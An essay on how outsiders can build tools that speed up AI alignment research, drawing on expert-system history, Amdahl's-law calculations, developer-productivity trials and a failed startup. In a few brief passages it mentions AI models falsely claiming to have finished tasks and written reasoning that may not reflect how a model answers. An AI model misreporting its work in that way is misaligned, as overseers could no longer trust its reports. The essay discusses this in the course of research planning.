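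Many of the users in these studies are also firms with engineers. An oil company employs people who know what goes wrong in a refinery and people who can design a better one, and they can talk to each other every day. So these studies are evidence for having both kinds of knowledge in one place, but they don't show that a biologist who can't program would build better laboratory software than a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory.

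### Founders who knew the industry

A study of founders can avoid the problem with the 80% if it includes start-ups that failed. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative data on firms, workers and owners to study start-ups systematically. It found that founders with prior experience in the specific industry succeeded at much higher rates. Youth wasn't an advantage. The founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new ventures were 45.0 years old on average when they started, and the results were similar for high-technology sectors, entrepreneurial hubs and founders who sold their firms or took them public.

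This is the best evidence here that outsiders are at a disadvantage, because it compares success rates. But experience may not explain the whole difference. People who have spent years in an industry also tend to have savings, contacts and potential customers, and will probably leave a good job only for a promising idea. An outsider who spent a year learning the field would gain some of the knowledge but few of these other advantages.

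The study also measures something different from what Wentworth had in mind. A start-up can grow quickly by selling to managers who never use the product, which he wouldn't count as success. The study also measures experience in the start-up's own industry, which may not be its customers'. A founder who used to work for another maker of laboratory software knows that business well but may never have run an experiment. The equivalent in alignment would be someone who has already built research tools but could still lack alignment expertise.

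Even with a large advantage, most experienced founders won't be among the most successful. If only one venture in a thousand counts as a success, a founder with ten times the average chance still fails 99% of the time. Experience is a good reason to prefer one team over another, but not to expect that team to succeed.

### Interviewing the experts

Programmers have tried before to build AI tools for fields they didn't know. An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow speciality using knowledge its builders have written down, often as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) describes the knowledge engineer, who applies the methods of AI research to problems that require an expert's knowledge. Until methods for learning this knowledge from data became practical, engineers got it mainly by interviewing or testing human experts. This was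 slow and difficult, and people came to call the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Part of the difficulty was that experts couldn't simply recite what they knew. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed several projects and advised engineers to watch experts solve real cases, because experts' descriptions of their work can differ from what they do. The engineer wrote down the apparent procedure, then tried to solve a case by following it while the expert watched. The expert quickly noticed missing or wrong steps. At first, every case revealed something important that the engineer had left out.

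Pride was a program built at Xerox to help engineers design the parts that move paper through a copier. Its builders found that no single expert had all the knowledge they needed. Some engineers could produce a plausible design but couldn't analyse whether it would work, while others mostly analysed their colleagues' designs. Before writing any code, the builders wrote a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, and circulated it among the experts for correction. They then solved new design problems by following the document exactly, which helped expose knowledge that the experts had been using without mentioning it.

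Relying on one expert caused trouble for the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements of the tilt of rock layers in oil wells. Its builders learned late in the project that the expert who supplied the initial rules worked in a very different style from many others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues suggest starting with one expert, to get a clear picture of the task, and bringing in others soon after.

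The best-known success in their review is R1, which the computer company DEC and John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began in 1978. R1 read a customer's order for a VAX computer, added or replaced parts where the order was incomplete or inconsistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Three earlier attempts to automate this job had failed, partly because conventional programming made it hard to change the pieces of knowledge or see how they interacted.

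The first prototype, tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules. Turning it into a working product, XCON, took more than 50 person-years and brought the total to about 3,500 rules. Almost half of the new rules refined knowledge or improved the output, and the rest covered other types of computer or extended the task, for example to the layout of cables. DEC nearly cancelled the project three times because people had expected the prototype to perform like an expert and it kept making mistakes. But a group at DEC sorted the reported problems by cause, such as a wrong part description or a missing rule, and made a specific person responsible for each kind. By 1986 the program configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems, and Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months.

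R1 shows that a team can build a very good tool with knowledge it lacked at the start, so the dependency Wentworth describes isn't always circular. It also shows how much work this can take, even for a task as routine as checking computer orders. Bobrow and colleagues chose three successful projects as their case studies, so these don't show how often such projects succeed.

They advise choosing only tasks that take an expert an hour or two and come up often enough to supply plenty of test cases. They turned down a request for a program to design device controllers because each controller was different. They also wanted experts who had solved the problem many times, had a strong interest in the result and could give the project a significant part of their working time. Those requirements are hard to meet in alignment, where Wentworth counted the experts on the hard problems in the low dozens.

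With tasks this narrow, the method could work very well. In *Tiger in a Cage*, a 1993 retrospective, Feigenbaum wrote that expert systems often performed at "world-class levels of competence" in narrow areas. But Bobrow and colleagues also warn that engineers who have worked with experts for a while sometimes come to believe they have become experts themselves. A builder who has interviewed alignment researchers for three months could easily make the same mistake, because they know the vocabulary and can follow a discussion but may still be unable to tell a good research proposal from a bad one.

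### What changes when the tool is for alignment

A biologist who tries a program for planning experiments can usually tell within weeks whether it saves time. People noticed R1's mistakes too, because a wrongly configured order could leave a customer waiting for parts, and customers paid only once their machines worked. Tool builders from outside a field make up for their inexperience by seeing failures like these.

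A tool for aligning systems much smarter than people may get no such correction, because there are no such systems to try its advice on. By the standards of the expert-system builders, this would be a terrible choice of task, because it has no test cases with known answers and no experts who have solved the problem before. Bobrow and colleagues say it isn't enough to have "somebody with a theory about how cases like this should be handled", and a theory is the most that anyone has for aligning superhuman systems. Alignment isn't unique in lacking experts. *Learning Linear Causal Models* notes that there are no human experts to interview for many tasks people would like to give to computers and robots.

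The difficulty of learning from failures in alignment affects experts as well as outsiders, so experience may be worth less there than in biology. A biologist with ten years in the laboratory has seen hundreds of experiments go wrong, while an alignment researcher with ten years' experience has never seen a proposal tried on a superhuman system. The researcher's experience is still worth something, because they have watched colleagues find holes in a lot of proposals and have probably learned to spot some of those holes. Nobody can work out from start-ups or oil refineries how large this advantage is, and neither a factor of ten nor a reduction of 30 to 80% carries over to this kind of work.

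The comparison works better for research on the models we already have. Suppose a tool searches them for a specific kind of misbehaviour, such as false claims to have finished a task. Researchers have read many transcripts of this, so a builder can watch them judge real cases, write down how they do it, test the result on new cases and ask them about the mistakes. This is much closer to R1 than to the alignment of superhuman systems, and an outsider with good access to researchers has a reasonable chance of building it.

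Such a builder still has to worry about whether the problem will last. Another Xerox project, Darn, was a program to help technicians diagnose and repair a computer's disk unit, a job that took up 30 to 50% of the repair group's resources. The team worked on a prototype for three months and then had to stop for another three. When they came back, a new disk had replaced the old one. Technicians could just swap its single circuit board, so nobody needed the program any more. AI models change quickly too, and a builder who works closely with alignment researchers is more likely to hear that they expect a problem to disappear with the next model.

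## Finding the research step worth speeding up

A builder first has to choose which step of the research to help with. Wentworth expects most builders from outside the field to make tools for steps that weren't slowing anyone down. In his 2023 post on tools for alignment research, he imagines builders bringing him four tools, all of which disappoint him. He orders them by how well each builder understands his bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole research process.

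### Four tools that miss the bottleneck

The least promising tool is a wrapper for a language model that generates random ideas. Wentworth replies that researchers already have plenty of those. One commenter points out that if an idea consists of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n possible ideas. For n = 100, that is about 10^30, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 40 quadrillion years.

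Another commenter defended the idea generator, arguing that its noise could be useful even though nobody expects it to solve the problem. People tend to keep thinking along the same lines, and a loosely relevant remark can prompt them to think differently, as a chat with a colleague does, but without taking up the colleague's time. The commenter hadn't tried this, expected only a modest benefit and worried that users might start to favour ideas that merely sound right.

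Someone else argued that a field without an agreed approach needs stranger ideas. Wentworth answered that he would welcome a researcher with a new programme, but only one who understood the problems and the constraints on a solution. Nearly all random ideas satisfy none of the known constraints, so someone who knows those constraints would still have to sort through the ideas.

Current models do much better than random, and Anthropic's have passed its alignment team's brainstorming interview. But this makes ideas even more plentiful. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report on AI agents that run alignment experiments, also says that exciting research directions far outnumber researchers. It concludes that the field is short of people to pursue them, whereas Wentworth thinks the field is short of people who can tell which ones are any good.

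He is more positive about a coding environment, which he calls useful and would try. But it wouldn't make much difference to him, because coding an experiment takes hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months.

A theorem prover is closer to his main work, finding the right operationalizations. If he can't prove what he wants from a definition, he learns that the definition doesn't work, but not how close it is to working, so he has little idea what to change.

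Proving theorems is also only part of formalizing a theory. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* lists four other tasks: working out which concepts and theorems the theory needs, translating them into the prover's language, breaking big theorems into smaller ones, and finding out why the prover rejected something. The models first chosen for the article were designed only to prove individual theorems. *LLMs for Alignment Research* suggests connecting a language model to a prover and teaching it to formalize selected parts of the user's reasoning, which would help with the translation too. Such an assistant might also work out which extra assumption would make a failed proof work. That would give Wentworth some idea of how close his definition was, but not of whether the theorem was worth proving.

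The model fine-tuned on ad hoc operationalizations at least targets the right step. Wentworth thinks its builder can't fix the examples without experience in the field, because what the examples lack is hard to put into words. A commenter doubted this and thought a good understanding of the philosophy of mathematics might be enough to choose better ones.

The same commenter said that finding an operationalization depends partly on knowing what mathematics already exists, which takes years to learn. The commenter's example was infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty. Its creators had apparently worked out from scratch a lot of mathematics that was already part of the theory of imprecise probability. Another commenter replied that infra-Bayesianism is significantly more general, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment researchers need is already in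 the literature. A tool that pointed researchers to the relevant mathematics would help with the step Wentworth cares about. Its builder would need to know a lot of mathematics but perhaps not much about alignment, so this may be one of the better opportunities for an outsider.

### How much a faster step speeds up the whole project

Suppose a step takes a share p of a project's time, and a tool makes that step s times as fast. The step now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

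S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the share of time a step takes limits how much speeding it up can help the whole project. If coding takes 10% of the time and a tool makes it ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.10. Even an infinitely fast coding tool would give just 1.11, because the other 90% of the work takes as long as before. If choosing the experiment takes 70% of the time and a tool only doubles its speed, the factor is 1.54.

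Wentworth's "hours to days" and "weeks to months" are ranges, so the table shows three combinations. It uses a five-day working week and excludes all other work, such as writing up the results.

| Coding the experiment | Choosing the experiment | Coding's share of the time | Overall speed-up if coding is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if choosing is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 weeks | 23% | 1.26 | 1.63 |
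| 2 days | 6 weeks | 6% | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| Half a day | 12 weeks | 1% | 1.01 | 1.98 |

Choosing is the better target in every row of the table, even with a much smaller assumed improvement. But these figures describe Wentworth's kind of research, and other alignment researchers divide their time very differently. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* covers 22 responses to a March 2022 survey. One respondent spent 70 to 75% of their interpretability time on coding and debugging. Another, who ran reinforcement learning experiments, put programming at 50%, reading at 20% and developing ideas at 15%.

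Coding ten times as fast would have made the interpretability researcher 2.7 to 3.1 times as fast overall and the other respondent 1.8 times as fast. A tool that Wentworth would barely notice could have nearly tripled another researcher's speed, so a builder has to decide whose research to help before working out which step to speed up.

The respondent who spent 15% of their time on ideas thought this was probably the most valuable part of their work. The formula can't capture this, because it measures how quickly someone finishes a project, not whether the project was worth doing. Suppose that choosing an experiment and running it take two weeks each, and that half of all experiments are useless. Each useful result then takes eight weeks on average. Doubling the speed of either step reduces this to six weeks. A tool that helped the researcher avoid all the useless experiments would reduce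 it to four, even if it made neither step faster.

### What coding agents do to the shares

Coding agents have made some of the 2022 figures outdated. If coding took 70% of a researcher's time and an agent makes it ten times as fast, coding then takes only 19% of the remaining time. Making it ten times faster again would speed up the whole project by a factor of just 1.2. A builder who relied on the old figures would work on a step that Anthropic and others have already sped up, and would probably compete with them. For Wentworth, the agents change much less. In the middle row of the table, coding falls from 6% of the time to under 1%, and choosing takes nearly all of it either way.

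The informal poll at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the overall gain. If a team's output is proportional to its size, managers who would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools think the tools make their teams about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. If coding became ten times as fast, the formula gives that gain when coding previously took 11 to 28% of the team's time. But coding may have sped up less than tenfold, or the managers may have misjudged the overall gain.

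Agents also add work, because someone has to check what they produce. If checking takes a share c of the original project time, the formula becomes S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c). For a researcher who spends half their time coding, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast without checking, but only 1.5 times as fast if checking takes 10% of the original time. A builder might therefore do better to make agents' experiments easier to check than to make the agents code faster.

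Quick experiments can also reduce the time researchers spend choosing what to run. A researcher who can get a rough result in an afternoon may try five experiments instead of spending a month deciding between them. This works if the researcher can tell from the results which experiment was worth running. One respondent to the 2022 survey found it really hard to think of experiments that they could convince themselves would advance the theory, so five quick results wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

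People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was of this kind. The survey covered the whole company, so it doesn't show how alignment researchers spend their time. But it does show a problem with comparing how people divide their time before and after they get a new tool, since some of the later tasks are new.

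### Logs, observation and surveys

The simplest way to find p is to ask a few researchers to keep a log of their working and waiting time over several projects. A training run may take three days, but making it faster won't help much if the researcher has plenty to do in the meantime. The log should also record which work the researcher later threw away, and why. Otherwise, three weeks spent coding an experiment that could never have answered the question will look like a coding problem, when the mistake was choosing that experiment.

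Logs are a poor way to study thinking. One respondent to the survey spent 20% of their time staring into space and letting ideas come up. They considered this extremely important, but usually knew only that they were thinking hard about some topic, not what was going on in their mind. As with expert systems, a builder can learn more by watching a real piece of work and asking about it. Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, an interview method for drawing out knowledge that experts don't usually put into words, starts with a diagram of the whole task that marks the mentally difficult parts. This shows the interviewer which parts to ask about.

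A survey reaches more people but in less depth. In a 2022 survey, respondents said they spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. They said their bottlenecks included having too many papers to read, slow writing, difficult mathematics, slow coding and difficulty formulating problems. One respondent had produced far too many ideas to organise or find again, which is the opposite of the problem an idea generator solves.

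Conversations with other researchers were the most common source of insight. One person spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas and found it the most valuable thing they did, but lacked the contacts to do more of it. Making those conversations ten times as fast would speed up their work by only about 2% and would probably ruin the discussion. A tool that gave them another hour of good discussion could help much more.

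This may be why many respondents strongly agreed that feedback on their writing from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers would make them more productive. They showed less interest in a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT wrote the posts. Some worried that writing assistants would fill the forum with half-digested thoughts and make good work by newcomers harder to notice.

The organisers had told people to assume that the tools would work, however unrealistic this was with GPT-3, so the answers are better evidence of what researchers wanted than of what would have helped them. There were only 22 responses, so one or two people could change the ranking. The organisers thought that researchers' current workflows were very likely not the best ones, and expected to learn a lot more by letting people try prototypes.

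Jacques Thibodeau, who worked on the survey, later described another way to choose a step. He imagines how someone might solve alignment, works backwards to the research this would require, and looks for tools that would speed up that research. This avoids spending a year on a common annoyance that has little to do with solving alignment. But the method depends heavily on expertise, because someone with a poor idea of what a solution requires will choose the wrong research to speed up.

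### Feeling faster and being faster

Users can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

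The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. With AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the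 tasks where they most wanted its help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of what coding tools do. METR thinks developers probably get more of a speed-up from AI in 2026 than in early 2025, but METR can't tell from its data how much more. Builders still shouldn't rely on user satisfaction, since people who were slower with AI thought they had been faster. They should time real tasks with and without the tool before users become unwilling to work without it.

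Such a trial would be much harder to run on the choice of experiments. The 246 tasks in METR's first trial took about two hours each. If choosing an experiment takes six weeks, 246 choices would take 28 researcher-years, and people would still have to judge whether the choices were good. A builder working on this step will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how often researchers drop a project after seeing the tool's objections and still think months later that they were right to drop it.

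### Twice as fast, or ten times

Wentworth finds it plausible that weak AI tools could double the speed of research on the hard problems, and his optimistic estimate is a factor of five to ten. He thinks such tools have a limit because most of the important thinking still goes through the person using them. Google search, for example, is helpful but didn't quickly make research a hundred times faster. To double the speed of research, a tool has to remove at least half of the time it takes. A factor of five requires removing at least 80%, and a factor of ten at least 90%. If a researcher spends 30% of a project on thinking that no tool can shorten, even perfect tools for everything else will make the project only about 3.3 times as fast.

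He means the speed of the steps that limit research on the hard problems. He expects five- to tenfold gains in general writing or coding to be easier, but doesn't think they would matter as much. Nobody has measured a gain of the kind he means, and his numbers are guesses. Thibodeau aimed higher, for at least a tenfold speed-up or a few specific breakthroughs, though he was still wondering when to give up if the approach didn't produce results.

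Wentworth compares the difficulty of speeding up research five to ten times to that of reliably producing researchers as good as the Nobel prizewinners from before the Second World War. Both require someone to notice the skills that make the best researchers so good, describe them clearly enough to pass on, and reproduce them. The tool he suggests starts from one kind of skill.

### Showing what researchers keep in their heads

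In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, Wentworth argues that experts often keep track of extra information while they work, usually without mentioning it and sometimes without noticing. A good programmer keeps a rough estimate of how long an algorithm will take to run, and a good writer tracks where the reader is getting confused. When mathematicians explained a theorem to the physicist Richard Feynman, he made up an example, picturing balls that changed colour or grew hair as the mathematicians added conditions. If the theorem wasn't true of his example, he told them it was false.

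Someone who watched Feynman catch these errors couldn't have seen how he did it. Wentworth hypothesizes that asking experts what they are tracking will often reveal it, because they can describe it once they know to pay attention to it. A commenter doubted that asking would be enough, since experts have usually forgotten how much a beginner doesn't know.

If he were building research tools, Wentworth would first try to put this information on the screen. Researchers could then keep track of more things at once and explain their thinking to others more easily. For example, a researcher could write equations on the left side of the screen while an AI system fills the right side with typical examples, pictures or stories. For a researcher writing prose, the system could predict a reader's objections or show where the reader will lose interest. A programming tool could show the dimensions of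 a large array instead of thousands of numbers, or estimate how long each part of the program will take to run. Wentworth expects these guesses to be wrong in many ways, and advises builders to improve them by making a prototype for one or a few researchers.

Language models in 2026 can do much of this, and a tool built on them could help with the step he finds hardest. Suppose a researcher defines a lie as a false statement that the model has the information to correct. The tool could give an example of a model that has the information but overlooks it, which fits the definition even though most people wouldn't call it a lie. It could also give an example of a model that misleads its user with true statements, which the definition doesn't cover. The researcher would still decide what to do about these cases, but would find them in a minute instead of a week.

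Feynman's examples were useful because he tested the theorem against them, and they sometimes disproved it. A tool that produced only typical lies would make a bad definition look good, and a researcher who had stopped making up their own examples might not notice. The builder should ask for cases where the definition gives the wrong answer, and check with a researcher that those cases are more than quibbles.

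Copying experts too closely is also risky. Another commenter on *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* was sceptical of doing this in conceptual alignment research, where nobody knows which approach will work. Someone who studies how the experts think may pick up their blind spots and end up working on a part of the problem where the experts are already stuck. A tool could spread those habits to everyone who uses it. Builders can reduce this risk by letting users choose what the tool displays, so that a researcher with a different approach can track something else.

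## Bringing expert knowledge into the design

A builder who has chosen a research step still has to learn what researchers get wrong at that step and how they recognise a good result. There are at least six ways to get this knowledge into a tool, and each takes a lot of somebody's time.

### What an interface designer has to know

Any mechanic could have added the rubber wheel that stopped pilots from accidentally retracting the landing gear, but first somebody had to notice that different pilots were making the same mistake, and that they made it because the levers looked alike. (Wentworth calls the story a parable and isn't sure that the plane was a B-52.)

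The Metaformalism Copilot, an open-source tool from a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, applies the same idea to mathematical arguments. It helps users translate an argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A language model can write Lean code that passes the check but proves something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The Copilot therefore breaks the argument into separate claims and writes each one in ordinary mathematical notation before producing any code. Users can correct the text at both stages, while it's still easy to compare with what they meant.

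A designer who didn't know about this error would probably have left out the extra stages, because going straight from the argument to the code is quicker and most users would be satisfied with a valid proof.

The Copilot also looks less like a chat, an approach Wentworth suggested for GPT-3. It presents generated text as the result of a user's action rather than a character's reply, and users can request a structured critique with one button.

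Wentworth sees two limits to such fixes. The smaller one is that some ideas take several steps to explain. A short label can remind users that GPT-3's text isn't a judgement about the world, but it can't explain why a definition of honesty that works for today's models might fail for a more capable one. The more serious limit, which he sees for all alignment tools, is that the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent. Designing a good interface therefore takes expertise in both alignment and interface design.

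### Doing the research first

Wentworth's main advice to tool builders is to do object-level work for a while. He suggests they switch to tools only after making some progress of their own, because they will then know first-hand what produces progress.

Jacques Thibodeau had already tried this. After releasing a dataset of alignment writing and helping with the 2022 survey, he spent six months developing his expertise at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In his reply to Wentworth, he mostly agreed with the advice and said six months probably hadn't been enough. He planned to keep doing research and build tools for whatever slowed him down, so that each tool would have at least one user.

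By July 2024 Thibodeau was building an Alignment Research Assistant inside a code editor. He listed several bottlenecks that an outsider might not have thought of. For example, a researcher could run a simple experiment in 24 hours but took a long time to repeat it properly with different models and datasets. Many researchers also used language models less than they wanted to, because good prompts took time to write and the models lacked enough information about their projects. He gave himself two or three months to find out whether the assistant was useful to other people. In the long run he hoped to make alignment research 10 to 100 times as productive.

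Later, Thibodeau wrote that most of the gains from AI so far had been in coding and learning, and that getting agents to work well was still a struggle.

In 2025 he founded Coordinal Research with Ronak Mehta, a machine-learning engineer who had also been through MATS. One of their tools, Seed, helped researchers turn an idea into a detailed specification and some initial code. The other took a research plan, ran the experiments and wrote a report, for roughly $100 per research question, excluding the cost of graphics processors. They had collected over 400 open questions in AI safety to run through it.

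Thibodeau's research background probably helped him see what could go wrong with such a system. In his funding proposal, *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, he noted that models that reason in writing might be easier to check, but that the writing may not reflect how they reach their answers. An engineer who had never worked on alignment might have treated the written reasoning as a reliable record.

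Coordinal still failed. Thibodeau left in October 2025, and Mehta began winding it down in 2026. Thibodeau has since been looking into which physical defences against dangerous AI his startup could speed up, such as tamper-evident supply chains for chips.

Mehta's explanation has little to do with alignment expertise. The large AI companies build general research platforms anyway, and faster. Claude Code made an early version of Coordinal's agent software obsolete. Coordinal raised $125,000, which was enough for two salaries for at most about six months after paying for computing and contractors. But Mehta may have lost his last chance because he lacked expertise. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, citing insufficient research experience.

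This is only one case, and Coordinal might have failed anyway with more experienced founders. But it does show that a builder can't assume any six months of research is enough. Thibodeau's work at MATS included methods for editing what a model has learned. Such work teaches a lot about running experiments, but probably much less about the hard problems Wentworth has in mind.

A commenter on Wentworth's post preferred to learn what progress looks like from a good write-up rather than spend five years forming their own intuitions. The commenter also asked why it would be worse for 1,000 people to make 1,000 tools now than for them all to do research first. One answer is that somebody would have to find the good tools among them. If an expert needs two hours to judge each one, 1,000 tools will take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Still, reading a write-up is a quick way to start,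 and a builder who wants to avoid well-known mistakes may not need much more.

### Taking an expert as a cofounder

Wentworth says builders can sometimes found the project with an expert instead. He thinks the expert has to be a full cofounder, because an adviser who gives the project a little time isn't a good substitute.

He doesn't explain this in detail, but his main argument suggests a reason. An adviser mostly answers the questions the builder asks, and a builder who doesn't know how the research goes wrong won't know what to ask. A cofounder who works on the tool every day can object to decisions the builder didn't think were worth discussing.

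Experts' time is scarce, and spending it on building tools takes research away from the whole field. Suppose thirty researchers have enough experience of the hard problems, and one of them leaves to build a tool. The other 29 have to become about 3.4% more productive to make up for the lost research. If only four of them use the tool, those four have to become 25% more productive.

Experts who want to start something can also start a research organisation. In issue 461 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment theory startup Timaeus have formed a nonprofit called Sequent to develop techniques that would give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. A builder who approaches researchers like these has to convince them that a tool would achieve more than their own research.

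Even an expert who agrees to help may end up doing other work. Mehta says he was trying to do three jobs at Coordinal (organisation builder, research engineer and cloud engineer) while also raising money. A cofounder who spends most of the week on grant applications may contribute no more alignment knowledge than an adviser would.

Cofounders also leave. After Thibodeau, Mehta worked with another cofounder for about three months before they separated too. He thinks both separations were the right decision, and that the advice to have a cofounder partly serves to protect funders. If the expert cofounder leaves, the builder keeps only the knowledge the team has written down or built into the tool.

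### Building for a few researchers

Wentworth advises building a prototype for one or a few researchers. This approach depends on the developer focusing on making those people much more productive and revising the tool quickly.

For example, a builder could watch a researcher plan an experiment on Monday, give them a rough prototype on Wednesday and see by Friday which parts the researcher has ignored. If this takes two hours of the researcher's time each week, or 5% of a 40-hour week, the tool has to save at least that much time before the researcher gains anything. Two hours a week is still a far smaller commitment than cofounding a company.

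Coordinal had planned to work with a small group of researchers before offering its tools more widely. Mehta later admitted that he had built for himself and hadn't shown anyone his work, because he rarely thought it was ready. In February 2026 he demonstrated the app to a friend, who couldn't figure it out. It had too many settings, and his friend couldn't tell how large a task to enter in the main text box, which Mehta had designed to accept any research task.

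The software behind the app was improving quickly at the time. Its average score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, excluding outliers, and Mehta spent around $30,000 on computing. But benchmark scores couldn't show that a new user wouldn't know what to type, which he would have learned within an hour if he had shown someone a rough version a year earlier.

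The main weakness of this approach is that the tool may suit only the people who helped build it. A builder can test this by giving it to a researcher from another part of the field without explaining how it works. Neither quick revisions nor other user studies will reveal a failure that all the test users overlook.

### Training a model on researchers' corrections

In April 2024 Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed in *LLMs for Alignment Research* pairing safety researchers with engineers who specialise in generative AI. The engineers would build tools and train models, and the researchers would test them and give feedback. He thought this could work between two people or two organisations.

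Demski found language models useful for programming but not for his own work in mathematical philosophy. This puzzled him, because both involve translating ordinary language into something formal. The models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and repeated his points back to him. He acknowledged that he hadn't run systematic experiments and that programming help may have impressed him only because he is a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher. Most of his experience was with Claude models older than Claude 3, so it is weak evidence about current models.

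He thought a thumbs-up or thumbs-down didn't give a model enough information, and designed a more detailed way to correct it:

1. The researcher highlights a faulty passage, such as an invented reference.
2. The system suggests several corrections, and the researcher picks one or writes a better one.
3. The system proposes changes to the model's constitution, the written principles that guide its behaviour, so that it will avoid similar mistakes.
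4. The system shows examples of how the model would behave after the change, including possible side effects. The researcher revises the change until these look right.

This could capture knowledge that researchers find hard to describe in an interview, because they only have to recognise what is wrong with a particular answer. It would also teach the model how to work with researchers, such as how much detail they want.

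Demski included the preview because training can have effects that nobody intended. When he discussed alignment with Claude, it kept presenting Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, as the solution to whatever problem he raised. He believed Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. A research assistant with a similar bias towards its trainers' favourite theory could do a lot of harm, especially if many researchers used it. Another researcher, who uses language models to explore many continuations of a text, has complained that training on human ratings makes GPT models worse at this by reducing the variety of their output.

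The experts would have to spend a lot of time on corrections. At three minutes each, 1,000 corrections take 50 hours. Demski had the impression that fairly small amounts of text would be enough, but couldn't find a recommended amount. A builder should first try better prompts, or give the model a collection of alignment papers to search. Some people who replied to Demski were already working on a chatbot of this kind. It could show users what researchers had written, but it couldn't learn from them which of those ideas were good.

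#### Collaborating instead of automating

Demski wanted AI systems to collaborate with researchers, and thought companies were too keen on systems that take a request and complete it alone. Such systems are easier to train and to imagine, and they appeal to the people who control budgets. A company can train an image generator on finished pictures, but to build a system that collaborates well with artists, it needs to know how they work.

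He gives the example of his brother, who told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game. His brother had a specific idea, but the chatbot immediately gave him generic advice. A better collaborator would first have asked what kind of game he wanted to make. The same problem could be much worse in research, where a system might spend a week running experiments on a question that the researcher hadn't finished explaining.

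Demski also thought that OpenAI's goal of an automated alignment researcher was a mistake. If someone's main approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research, it isn't clear what research the AI is supposed to speed up. He therefore wanted the researchers in his pairs to have their own approach to alignment, other than making language models useful for it.

A commenter replied that most people building research assistants don't plan to "turn it on and leave the building", but want to describe an experiment and have an AI system help them implement it quickly. Demski agreed that nobody planned to leave the building, but still thought that automation shouldn't be the stated goal. This matters for design because a builder who aims at automation will try to make the system ask fewer questions, while Demski would want it to ask good ones.

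#### Whether the same tools speed up capabilities

The commenter who mentioned leaving the building had also asked whether people who research reinforcement learning or plan data centres wouldn't want a good AI collaborator too. Demski gave a different answer for each part of his proposal. He thought training on safety researchers' feedback would mainly make a model better at safety research. He expected the correction tool, which would work in any field, to make the existing problem of dangerous uses only somewhat worse. He was more worried about connecting language models to proof assistants, which he conceded would amount to building a generally useful AI and hoping the right people used it first.

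Someone else worried that a collaborative model would do net harm even if it helped everyone equally, because more people work on capabilities than on safety. Demski agreed and said the models should specifically emphasize safety research.

But in a simple model, equal help does no net harm. Suppose alignment researchers do *a* units of work a year and capabilities researchers do *c*, and that a tool multiplies their speeds by *s*ₐ and *s*꜀. By the time capabilities researchers have done *C* units of work, alignment researchers have done

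A = C × (a × *s*ₐ) / (c × *s*꜀)

If both speeds increase by the same factor, *A* stays the same, however many more people work on capabilities. If the tool makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research 1.2 times as fast, alignment researchers get 25% more done before AI reaches a given level. If those speedups are swapped, they get 20% less done.

The worry is still reasonable, because some useful work doesn't speed up. Governments, for example, would have less time to respond. A builder should therefore compare how much the tool helps each group, and check that the advantage for alignment is large enough to make up for the lost time.

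Coordinal planned to keep its infrastructure private and give access only to vetted alignment researchers. Restricting access makes sense for a tool that capabilities researchers can't get elsewhere. For a general research agent, it probably achieves little once companies sell similar products, and it means fewer people can tell the builder what is wrong with the agent.

### Studying other young sciences

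A builder could also make tools for young sciences in general, meaning fields that haven't yet agreed on a basic approach. Wentworth suggests starting with research in one of these fields, or preferably a few. The builder would then look for shared bottlenecks and make tools to remove them.

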